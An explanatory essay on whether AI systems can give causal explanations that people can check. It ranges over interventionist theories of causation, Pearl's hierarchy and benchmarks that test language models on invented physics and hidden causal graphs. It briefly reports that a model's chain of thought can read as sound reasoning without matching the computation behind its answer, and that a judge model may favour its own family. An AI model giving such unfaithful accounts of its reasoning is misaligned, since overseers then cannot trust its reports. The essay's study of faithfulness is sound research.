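# Whether and how AI systems can generate causal explanations that humans can check

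## What a causal explanation is and how one can be checked

A causal explanation states what produced a phenomenon and implies what would be different if the cause were different. Someone who says a dropped match caused a forest fire is also making a claim about what would have happened to the forest if nobody had dropped the match. AI systems now offer such explanations for events in the world, such as diseases and software crashes, and for the behaviour of other AI systems. Many of these explanations come from language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and plan experiments.

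People increasingly rely on results that an AI system found and no person derived. In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified the code the next day, and notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, making human insight part of the definition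 of a proof. One can reject that definition and count the theorem as proved, but still want to know why it holds.

A theorem has no causes, so the missing account there is not a causal one. But mathematicians can at least check a proof with Lean, and no comparable program can certify why a drug works, or why a model rated one defendant as dangerous and another as safe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

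### Causes as handles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat a cause as something we could manipulate to change its effect. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, the interventionist account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E.

Woodward requires an intervention on C to be surgical, meaning that it leaves E's other causes as they were. The intervention alone must determine the value of C. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C, and it must not stem from anything that affects E by such a route. For example, a doctor who gives patients a pill changes both whether they have taken the drug and whether they expect to recover. The expectation may help them even if the drug does nothing. A randomised experiment is the standard real-world approximation of a surgical intervention.

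Critics object that the interventionist account is circular because "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Interventionists concede that they cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. But they reply that testing whether C causes E requires causal knowledge only about other matters, such as how C came to have its value. Otherwise, nobody could learn from an experiment whether C causes E. The account also covers interventions that no human could carry out. For example, nobody can move the moon, but there is still a fact about how the tides would change if something moved it.

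On this view, an explanation works by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law can be used to calculate the strength of the field from the charge along the wire and the distance from it, and also to calculate the field that would result if someone twisted the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. The same test rules out a man's claim that he has not become pregnant because he takes birth control pills, since he would not have become pregnant without them.

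A causal explanation holds over a limited range of interventions. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far and it breaks. So a causal claim that has been right about every intervention anyone has tried can still be wrong about a new one.

### The barometer and the storm

A standard example in this literature uses a barometer. In a made-up climate, air pressure is low on 20% of days, and storms follow on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. The barometer tracks the pressure exactly, so its needle is down on low-pressure days and up on the rest.

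Someone who sees the barometer's needle down should expect a storm with 80% probability. Now suppose they force the needle down on a day picked without regard to the weather. This doesn't change the pressure, so the chance of a storm is the overall rate: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24.

| Needle | Chance of a storm if someone observes this | Chance of a storm if someone forces it |
|---|---|---|
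| Down | 80% | 24% |
| Up | 10% | 24% |

The explanation "the barometer causes storms" is false, but it gives a very good forecasting rule. Predicting a storm whenever the needle is down, and calm otherwise, is right on 88% of days, while always predicting calm is right on 76%. If a coin toss set the needle's position each morning, the same rule would be right half the time. An experimenter can check the explanation by forcing the needle down on 20 randomly chosen days. About 16 of those days would have storms if the explanation were true, but only about five will.

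The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this reasoning a formal shape. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects; here one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model:

- pressure = low on 20% of days, normal otherwise
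- needle = down if pressure is low, up otherwise
- storm = some function of pressure and the rest of the weather

Intervening on the needle means replacing its equation with "needle = down" and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this intervention as do(needle = down). P(storm | needle = down) is 0.80, while P(storm | do(needle = down)) is 0.24.

Watching for longer would not rule out a rival model in which pressure moves the needle and the needle brings the storm. Because the needle tracks the pressure exactly, that model fits every observation equally well. The same problem can arise without perfect tracking. The following example puts numbers into an algebraic version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are background factors. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U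 + V. Both equations for Z fit all the data on X, Y and Z equally well. But they conflict as causal claims. If someone raises Y by one unit and leaves X alone, Z rises by three according to the original equation and does not change according to the rewritten one.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what one observation tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Intervention covers what would happen if we acted, such as by banning cigarettes. Counterfactual questions are about how something that has already happened would have gone otherwise, such as whether aspirin was what stopped someone's headache. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe the levels as seeing, doing and imagining.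 A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but information from a lower level is generally not enough to answer a question at a higher one.

The barometer example shows the difference between association and intervention. The difference between intervention and counterfactual is harder to see, but the weather can illustrate it too. An experimenter who could set the air pressure might find storms on 80% of days at low pressure and 10% at normal pressure. The counterfactual question is whether one particular stormy low-pressure day would have been calm at normal pressure.

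Out of 100 days with the usual mix of background weather, 80 would have a storm at low pressure and 10 would have one at normal pressure. If those 10 days are all among the 80, then 10 of the 80 storms would have happened anyway, and the other 70, or 87.5%, depended on the low pressure. But the 10 might instead be among the 20 days that stay calm at low pressure, odd days on which low pressure prevents a storm. In that case, all 80 storms depended on low pressure. The experiment can't show which is true, because no day gets both pressures. The share of storms that depended on low pressure is therefore between 87.5% and 100%, and narrowing that range requires knowledge of the equation for storms.

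The levels also apply to neural networks. A language model computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called an activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a researcher can predict from the activation at one layer whether the model will refuse. This is only an association, because an earlier layer may cause both the activation and the refusal. If the researcher overwrites the activation and the rate of refusal changes, that is evidence from intervention. It supports the claim that changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions of the test, but it does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to get around it.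 At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes a single prompt that the model complied with and asks what change inside the network would have made it refuse.

Unlike the weather, a network can be rerun on the same prompt with one activation altered. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, since such claims usually go beyond the interventions anyone has performed. They also object that researchers often describe evidence of association in the language of intervention or counterfactuals. That objection seems fair. "This layer computes refusal" is a more exciting claim than "refusal is predictable from this layer", but it requires a different experiment.

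### Single events and the listener's knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes general causal claims, which are about kinds of event ("Drowsy driving causes crashes"), from singular ones, which are about particular events ("The drought caused the famine"). It also shows that singular claims can be awkward to assess. In its example, a terminally ill patient receives too much morphine through a clerical error and dies of the overdose. Nearly everyone agrees that the morphine caused her death, even though her disease is generally fatal and would have killed her anyway.

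The simple test of whether the effect would have failed to happen without the cause gives the wrong verdict when another cause would have produced the effect anyway. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would be enough to burn it down. Without one of the matches the forest still burns, so by the simple test neither match is a cause. Their solution, roughly, is to let the investigator hold other facts at values they did not actually have. If we suppose the second match was not dropped, the forest burns only if the first one was, so the first counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the second. The first part of the paper emphasizes that any such verdict is relative to a model. Someone has to choose which variables to include and which to leave in the background, and two closely related models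 can give different answers about whether one event caused another.

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to the person who asked. It is a fact that the listener does not yet know for certain and that, if true, would be a cause of the thing in question in every situation the listener considers possible. It should contain nothing superfluous. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer and spent years working in asbestos manufacturing. For a listener who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but doesn't know about his job, the job is the explanation. For a colleague who knows about the job but not that asbestos causes cancer, the explanation is the connection between asbestos fibres and cancer.

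Explanations can also be partial. For example, Victoria's holiday in the Canary Islands explains her tan only if it was sunny there, since she might have got the tan at a salon. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given that she went and came back tanned, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

The basic definition does not require an explanation to be true. The listener only has to be able to see that it would be a cause if it were true. Halpern and Pearl treat truth as a condition one can add, and for an explanation from an AI system, that is the condition that takes work to check. They also point out that people can create an explanation by adding a name to a model. People once used gods this way, and medicine gives names to clusters of symptoms. A label for a group of neurons, even one given confidently, could explain just as little.

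### Forms of explanation

An AI system can give an explanation as prose, an equation, a program or a causal graph, and the form affects how much there is to check. Prose can express any content and suits readers who don't know the field, but a sentence like "storms tend to follow falling pressure" gives no numbers and barely indicates what causes what. An equation gives numbers but doesn't by itself show the direction of cause. For example, the height of a flagpole determines the length of its shadow, and the same equation can be used to compute the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. A sceptic can run a program on new cases and compare its output with what happens, though a program can reproduce behaviour through a mechanism quite unlike the real one. A causal graph shows which interventions should have an effect and which should have none, but not how large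 the effects are or how they come about.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs. A randomised trial can establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how it works. Some philosophers hold that an explanation should describe the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps between cause and effect, in as much relevant detail as possible. Others reply that omitting detail can improve an explanation. Intermediate steps are useful for checking because each offers another place to intervene.

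### Three kinds of check

The most direct check is to compare the explanation with a known answer, called the ground truth. Someone who programmed a computer simulation of the barometer and its climate would know that the needle has no effect on the weather, and could mark an AI system's explanation right or wrong. Outside such artificial cases nobody has the answer, and a system that explains a simulated climate correctly may still explain a real one badly. When the explanation is in prose, someone also has to decide whether its wording matches the truth. Researchers can give that job to a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output, but the judge's mistakes then affect the score.

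Testing an explanation's predictions on new interventions doesn't require knowing the correct explanation in advance. This check can show that a barometer needle doesn't cause storms, and it works on real systems as well as simulated ones. But a bad intervention can make the result misleading. An experimenter who looks at the sky first, and pushes the needle down only when the pressure is low, will see storms 80% of the time and wrongly conclude that the needle causes them. The check also doesn't cover interventions nobody tried, such as stretching the spring until it breaks, and different explanations may pass the same set of tests. Some interventions are too expensive or unethical to carry out, and no test can refute an explanation vague enough to fit any outcome.

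One way to check an explanation is to read it and inspect each step. For a proof in Lean, a computer does this, and the result is as firm as anything in mathematics. Length soon limits what a person can check this way. Alpöge's written version of the Riemann proof is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). A causal explanation can also mislead even when every step is true. Suppose an explanation states that the pressure fell, then the barometer needle fell, then the storm came. Each statement is correct and so is the order, but a reader could check all of this and still wrongly infer that the needle brought the storm. Inspection can find false steps and contradictions, but it is much weaker at finding omissions.

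### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour can be convincing without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes an account of how the model decided from a sound argument for the answer. For example, a model might label a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in the background, but explain the label by accurately describing a wolf's muzzle. That explanation would be right about wolves but unfaithful, because it leaves out the snow that led to the label.

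Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's workings. People who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

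Better tests treat the explanation as a claim about the model and try to disprove it. If the highlighted words caused the answer, erasing them should change the answer, and erasing the other words should not. Another test measures how well a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, a property called simulatability.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters for chain of thought, the reasoning text that many language models write before they answer. This text may record how the model arrived at its answer, but a model can also learn to write text that people recognise as good reasoning whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point about systems that learn to explain from human-written explanations, where the training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. A model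 that grades such text by reading it has much the same limitation as a human rater, because it also sees the text and not the computation.

They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for different models, tasks and kinds of input than demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and somebody who looks hard enough will find an input on which the two diverge.

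## Explaining the laws of an invented world

A language model that correctly explains why planets orbit the sun may only be repeating a textbook. To test whether a model can work out an explanation for itself, researchers need phenomena that no textbook covers. One way to get them is to invent the physics, which also gives researchers a known correct answer to check the model's explanation against.

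Several benchmarks create invented worlds by changing familiar physics a little. NewtonBench has 324 tasks that alter known laws in 12 areas of physics. PhysGym has 97 problems and varies how much the agent knows in advance, and Gravity-Bench covers pairs of orbiting bodies. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tasks largely reveal which quantities matter, although identifying them is often the hard part of science. Its own benchmark has 22 worlds with stranger physics. In some, the agent cannot see all the particles, and in others the strength of a force changes over time.

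### How the test works

The agent is a language model that can run experiments through software. In each of up to 16 rounds, it can place test particles in the world and choose their starting positions, velocities and measurement times. In many worlds it can also set their charges. A charge here is any property that determines how strongly a particle exerts a force or responds to one, so mass is the charge for gravity. A simulator computes the particles' paths and returns them with about 5% noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. The agent is told that physics may differ from ours, but not what forces or hidden particles there might be.

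These experiments are interventions, and a correct force law predicts the results of other interventions, such as moving the source of the force or doubling its charge.

At the end, the agent submits a short explanation in prose and a law written as a Python function. To score the law, a program fits the law's free constants (five at most) to the agent's own data, then predicts the paths of test particles the agent has never seen. The program averages the squared distances between the predicted and true positions and divides by the variance of the true positions, so that scores are comparable between worlds with large and small movements. The result, called the normalised error, is 0 for a perfect law and about 1 for always guessing the average position.

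The model Claude Opus 4.6 scores each written explanation from 0 to 10 using a rubric that experts wrote for that world, and the researchers rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. One world has a Yukawa force, an attraction that fades exponentially at long range. For full marks, an explanation has to describe this fading, or "screening", and put its length scale between about 1 and 4 (the true value is 2). It also has to identify which property sets the strength of the source and which sets the moving particle's inertia. An explanation that describes the screening but gets a quantitative detail wrong earns 7 to 9, and one that describes an ordinary attraction earns 4 to 6.

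An attempt passes if its normalised error is below 0.1 and its explanation score is at least 0.9. The benchmark therefore combines two of the checks from the previous section, testing predictions on new interventions and comparing the explanation with a known answer.

### One world, two runs

In a world called "oscillator", one particle sits at the origin and exerts a force on a second particle that is free to move. The force is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them, as gravity would be in a two-dimensional world. It also varies as a cosine over time, so it alternates between attraction and repulsion. The paper's appendix describes two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in this world that differed only in the random seed.

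In the successful run, the agent began by testing a wide range of starting positions and measurement times. It noticed that the velocities were oscillating, so it took measurements over much longer periods in round 2. In round 3 it concluded that the force must depend on time itself and requested a fit to test this. It checked the fitted constants in round 4 and submitted a correct law, with 12 rounds unused.

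The other run also began with a sweep, but the agent interpreted the short-time data as showing a constant 1/r force. It then measured at very short times. It requested a fit in round 3, which failed with an error, and measured at even shorter times in round 4. It submitted the constant law in round 5.

A correct answer from GPT-5.5 in the same world shows why those were bad experiments. GPT-5.5's law multiplies the force by cos(πt/2). At t = 0.1 the force has weakened by only about 1%, which noise can easily hide. At t = 1 there is no force, and at t = 2 the force pushes the particle outwards at full strength. The failed run kept measuring at times when the constant law and the true law nearly agree, so its data could hardly contradict the constant law. GPT-5.5's prose described a 1/r force that alternates between attraction and repulsion every four time units, with a strength of 0.8 times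 the ratio of the particles' properties. The judge gave this description full marks, as the true strength is 5/(2π), or about 0.796.

### Better predictions, fewer passes

Wiemann and colleagues gave each of eleven models five attempts at every world. These are the results for the two strongest, the best open-weight model and an earlier Claude model:

| Model | Explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, within five |
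|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 passed fewer worlds than Opus, although its normalised error was about a fifth of Opus's. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5 had better explanations and lower errors. Its explanations did not improve noticeably after four rounds, though its errors kept falling. Opus improved on every measure with more rounds, and its explanations overtook GPT-5.5's at 16 rounds. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants instead of reconsidering the law.

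They also ran a version in which a program placed the particles at random. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments, and Opus made better use of the choice. Open-weight models did about as well either way, so their own experiments were apparently no more informative than random ones.

### Hidden particles and extra dimensions

Neither leading model succeeded in a world containing "dark matter", where 20 visible particles and 10 hidden ones attract the agent's probes. Neither model proposed hidden particles in any run. Opus exaggerated the pull of the visible particles to match what happened far away. In one run it measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times what the visible ones could produce, and attributed this to noise and chaotic close encounters.

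GPT-5.5 instead proposed a spring-like pull towards the centre. The mistake is understandable, because in two dimensions, matter spread evenly over a disc attracts anything inside it with a force proportional to the distance from the centre, as a spring would. But ten separate particles do not form an even disc, and GPT-5.5's law also failed the prediction test.

Another world has 30 background particles of three kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2. All ten runs by the leading models ended with a law that gave every particle the same strength. Releasing a probe close to a single isolated particle would have measured its strength directly, but neither model did this. In the world with an extra dimension, the force changes between 1/r and 1/r² depending on the distance. A smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 2 out of 10 for describing it as an inverse-square force with some friction, which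 that world does not have.

Wiemann and colleagues examined the 50 runs in which the leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, failed the prediction test on the eleven public worlds. In 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, the main problem was that it never considered the right kind of law. Opus 4.7 had the same main problem in 6 of its 30 failures. In 8 it chose experiments that couldn't distinguish between rival laws, and in 5 it wrote code that didn't match its prose. These counts are rough, because Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own.

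### How a wrong law can predict well

The test particles cover only some distances and times, and two laws can agree closely there but differ elsewhere. In the Yukawa world, for example, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a force proportional to 1/r^1.5 with no screening. Between distances of 1 and 2, the true force falls by a factor of about 2.75 and DeepSeek-R1's by 2.83. Between 4 and 8, DeepSeek-R1's again falls by a factor of 2.83, but the true force falls by a factor of 11. Test particles that stayed near the source would barely distinguish the two laws, even though only the true force has a limited range. In this case the test particles did expose the error, and the judge gave the explanation 3 out of 10.

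Free constants add to the problem, because fitting them can partly compensate for an equation of the wrong form. Good predictions are therefore weaker evidence for a law with many free constants than for a law with few.

In another example from the appendix, the predictions were nearly perfect but the explanation scored only 5 out of 10. The world's designers had generated its force with a fractional Laplacian, an unusual mathematical operator. Qwen3.5 described an ordinary inverse-square force, and the judge took marks off because the explanation missed the operator. But Qwen may not have been wrong. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian with exponent 1/2 produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The appendix gives the same figure as the analytic value for this world, and Qwen estimated 0.16. If the exponent is 1/2, Qwen found the right force,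 and no experiment available to it could have distinguished its description from the designers'.

The judge graded more leniently in another world, where the rubric required a "Hubble flow", an outward push that grows with distance. Opus described a "harmonic repulsion" instead, and the judge gave it full marks because the two are equivalent.

### The judge and the thresholds

The judge is a Claude model, like the benchmark's winner, Opus, and may favour its own family. Wiemann and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely given that the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Opus's at three of the four round budgets. This rules out a large bias but not a small one. At 16 rounds, Opus's explanations scored 0.61 and GPT-5.5's scored 0.59, each with an uncertainty of 0.03, so a bonus of a few hundredths for Claude's writing style could have put Opus ahead there while leaving GPT-5.5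 ahead at the smaller budgets.

They also find it reassuring that GPT-5.5 came out ahead on trajectory error, but a program calculates that error, so the result is not evidence about the judge. They accept that the concern remains and would prefer to average over several judges.

They also call their pass thresholds somewhat arbitrary. The normalised error threshold of 0.1 refers to squared distances, so the typical miss can be as large as 32% of the typical spread in the particles' positions, since 0.32 squared is about 0.1. For explanations, the Yukawa rubric uses a single description for scores of 7, 8 and 9, but of these, only a 9 can pass. The average scores are therefore more informative than the pass rates, and the two leading models have nearly the same average for explanation.

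### Good explanations with wrong equations

An agent can also explain a law correctly and still predict badly. In a DiscoverPhysics world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force in four of its five runs but failed the prediction test. One test particle heads straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite, and GPT-5.5's code couldn't calculate the particle's path correctly. In one run, the code placed the particle at x = −252.

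*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in this direction. Its benchmark pairs 44 real scientific relations with altered versions. Twenty are historical, and the other 24 come from papers published between April and September 2026, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The period of a real pendulum depends on its length and not on its mass, for instance, but in one altered version it grows with the fourth root of the mass. The agent has to submit a formula, an explanation and the conditions under which the formula holds.

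Comparing real historical laws with altered versions shows how much a model relies on memory. Without any observations, GPT-6 Astra's predictions were within the permitted tolerance in 57% of attempts for the real laws and in none for the altered ones. When it could choose its own experiments, those rates rose to 100% and 95%. But it found the exact formula for an altered historical law in only 1.7% of attempts. Zhao, He and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials to the data instead of looking for a physically motivated form, so this is another case of good predictions from the wrong law.

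GPT-5.6 Terra had the opposite problem on altered versions of the recent laws. Its explanations scored 0.815 out of 1 on average, but its predictions were within tolerance in only 5.6% of attempts, and it found the exact formula in 1.4%. Its average prediction score was 0.060, which for a single attempt would mean errors averaging about 16 times the tolerance.

The marking accounts for at least part of this. The judge gives credit for a correct description of how the inputs affect the outputs, a valid comparison or scaling consequence, and claims that the evidence supports. It is not shown the size of the numerical errors, and it is instructed to respect expressed uncertainty and not to demand an underlying mechanism. An agent could earn most of the marks by correctly reporting that one quantity rises with another, even if its formula gets the amount badly wrong. The DiscoverPhysics rubric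 for the Yukawa world requires more, so the same explanation might score quite differently on the two benchmarks. SciGame's judge, GPT-6 Astra, is also one of the contestants.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used real data to test whether formulas that predict better are also more scientifically valid. It gave 14 models 118 problems from current research and compared the formulas that pairs of models produced for the same problem. The formula that fitted unseen data better was also the more valid one 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even when one formula fitted much better, the figure rose only to 66.4%. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

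Huang and colleagues also had five human experts mark a sample of the answers. Their model judges agreed with the majority of the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A similar comparison would address the charge of favouritism in DiscoverPhysics more directly than the scores at different round budgets do.

A further test added new terms to published laws and let the models query a simulator. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of problems, the best result of any model. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form but none found the complete altered law.

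### Newer models and methods

DiscoverPhysics tested models that their developers have since replaced, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, using software that preserved its reasoning between steps, scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules. This ability doesn't extend to every physical puzzle. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on two hard levels of a game in which the player places a ball to set off a chain of collisions. By itself, the model solved 6% of one level and none of the other.

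An agent can also improve by keeping notes. One system turns earlier runs into reusable written skills and lists of common mistakes. With these, Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score rose from 0.516 to 0.853 in the oscillator world of DiscoverPhysics, and from 0.580 to 0.916 in another world. The skills came from practice runs on the same tasks, so some of the improvement may come from hints about the answer rather than better experimenting.

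The largest reported gains on DiscoverPhysics come from changing the form of the explanation. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent maintain several competing structural causal models of the world. The agent picks experiments on which the models' predictions differ most, then edits the models that were wrong and discards any edit that conflicts with earlier data. In the Yukawa world, the agent started with a 1/r force, which was too strong at middle distances, so it added screening and later a correction for very short distances.

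With this method, GPT-5.5 passed 56.4% of worlds in one attempt and 63.6% within five. In the same study, plain GPT-5.5 passed 7.3% and 27.3%. Wiemann and colleagues reported higher baseline figures for the model, so the fair comparison is between the two sets of results from this study.

Zhao, Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When the agent wrote its hypotheses as free prose instead of causal models, its average explanation score fell from 75% to 48%. When it chose experiments at random, the score fell to 47%. They also gave the finished causal models to Qwen3.6, a weaker model that had passed no worlds in five attempts. It passed 63.6% of the worlds when given causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed.

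## Recovering a hidden causal graph by experiment

In DiscoverPhysics, the agent had to find a force law. Finding a causal graph is a different task, and researchers have long disagreed about whether language models can do it or can only repeat causal statements they have read.

The dispute began with simple tests in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models, given the names of two variables, could usually identify which affected the other.

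*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models learn causal facts from text, as someone might learn that altitude affects temperature from Wikipedia rather than by collecting readings from cities and mountains. Observations alone normally can't settle what an intervention would do, but a model's observations include sentences in which people have written down the answer. Some of those sentences are false, which would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong. Zečević and colleagues also tested models and concluded that those of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts from text.

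They also accept that a model counts as "causal" with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever the answer came from. So the parrot objection matters mainly for questions that nobody has answered yet, since looking up the answer to a familiar question is sensible.

Later tests made it harder for models to succeed by reciting memorized text. CLadder (2023) contains about 10,000 questions generated from causal graphs, covering all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Corr2Cause tests whether models can infer causal relations from a list of correlations, and the models tested did poorly.

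Scores on such tests can be hard to interpret. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models on 454 short written cases. On the counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%, mainly because GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. GPT-5.2 hedged less when a second program sent back answers that did not follow from the model's own reasoning, so its score apparently understated its ability. The test also uses written questions, which a model can answer without gathering any evidence.

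### Crystals with hidden causes

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new structural causal model for every episode. The agent works in a video-game laboratory full of crystals. Hidden equations connect each crystal's properties, such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency. The property names are familiar, but the equations are random, so the agent can't work them out by recalling physics.

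The agent usually starts with two records of earlier crystals. It also has a "manipulator" crystal and can adjust some of that crystal's properties, but never the frequency. It gets 8 interventions when there are three variables and 24 when there are seven. It then has to predict the frequency of a separate "reactor" crystal that obeys the same equations. It can see the reactor crystal's other properties.

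At every step the agent also writes its current hypothesis in a fixed format, as a list of arrows and an equation for the frequency. A program compares this with the hidden model, so nobody has to interpret prose. The program calculates precision, the share of the agent's arrows that are real, and recall, the share of the real arrows that the agent found. It combines them into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

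### Telling two graphs apart

The following made-up episode has three variables: temperature (T), conductivity (C) and frequency (F). The two records read T = 20, C = 40, F = 130 and T = 30, C = 60, F = 190. Several graphs fit these numbers, including these two:

- temperature → conductivity → frequency, with C = 2T and F = 10 + 3C
- temperature ← conductivity → frequency, with T = C/2 and F = 10 + 3C

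More records that follow the same pattern would fit both graphs equally well. The manipulator crystal (T = 25, C = 50, F = 160) also fits both. So the agent intervenes by setting the temperature to 40.

CausaLab's interventions differ slightly from Pearl's. Setting a property replaces the constant in its equation but leaves the influence of its causes in place. In the first graph, nothing influences temperature, so it will read 40. In the second, conductivity still contributes 25, so temperature will read 65.

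| After setting temperature to 40 | T | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| If temperature affects conductivity | 40 | 80 | 250 |
| If conductivity affects temperature | 65 | 50 | 160 |

One reading settles the matter. Setting the conductivity would also work, because the temperature would respond only in the second graph.

Suppose the agent skips the experiment and guesses the wrong graph. If the reactor crystal has a conductivity of 70, the correct graph and the wrong one both give a frequency of 10 + 3 × 70 = 220. The agent will therefore predict the frequency correctly, and only the score for the arrows will show that its graph is wrong.

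### Accurate predictions, missing arrows

Yang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on up to 50 graphs of each size. The table gives the share of correct frequency predictions and the F1 score for the arrows. The Qwen3.5 results are from its "thinking" mode.

| Variables | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: arrows | GPT-5-mini: correct | GPT-5-mini: arrows | Qwen3.5: correct | Qwen3.5: arrows |
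|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 0.89 | 96% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.79 | 52% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.91 | 18% | 0.70 | 36% | 0.58 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.84 | 24% | 0.63 | 34% | 0.48 |
| 7 | 64% | 0.75 | 16% | 0.52 | 36% | 0.39 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a result from a variant with six variables, in which GPT-5.2 received 20 records and could not intervene. It predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but its F1 score was only 0.471. They conclude that correct predictions often do not reflect a correct understanding of the mechanism.

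In this variant, though, every arrow GPT-5.2 named was real, and its equation for the frequency was right. It found only 32% of the arrows because it left out those between the other properties. The prediction task does not require them, since the agent can read the reactor crystal's other properties directly. They would matter to someone asking how heating a crystal would change its frequency, because the heat might act through the conductivity. With five records and 20 interventions instead, GPT-5.2's F1 score rose to 0.80 and its accuracy fell to 80%.

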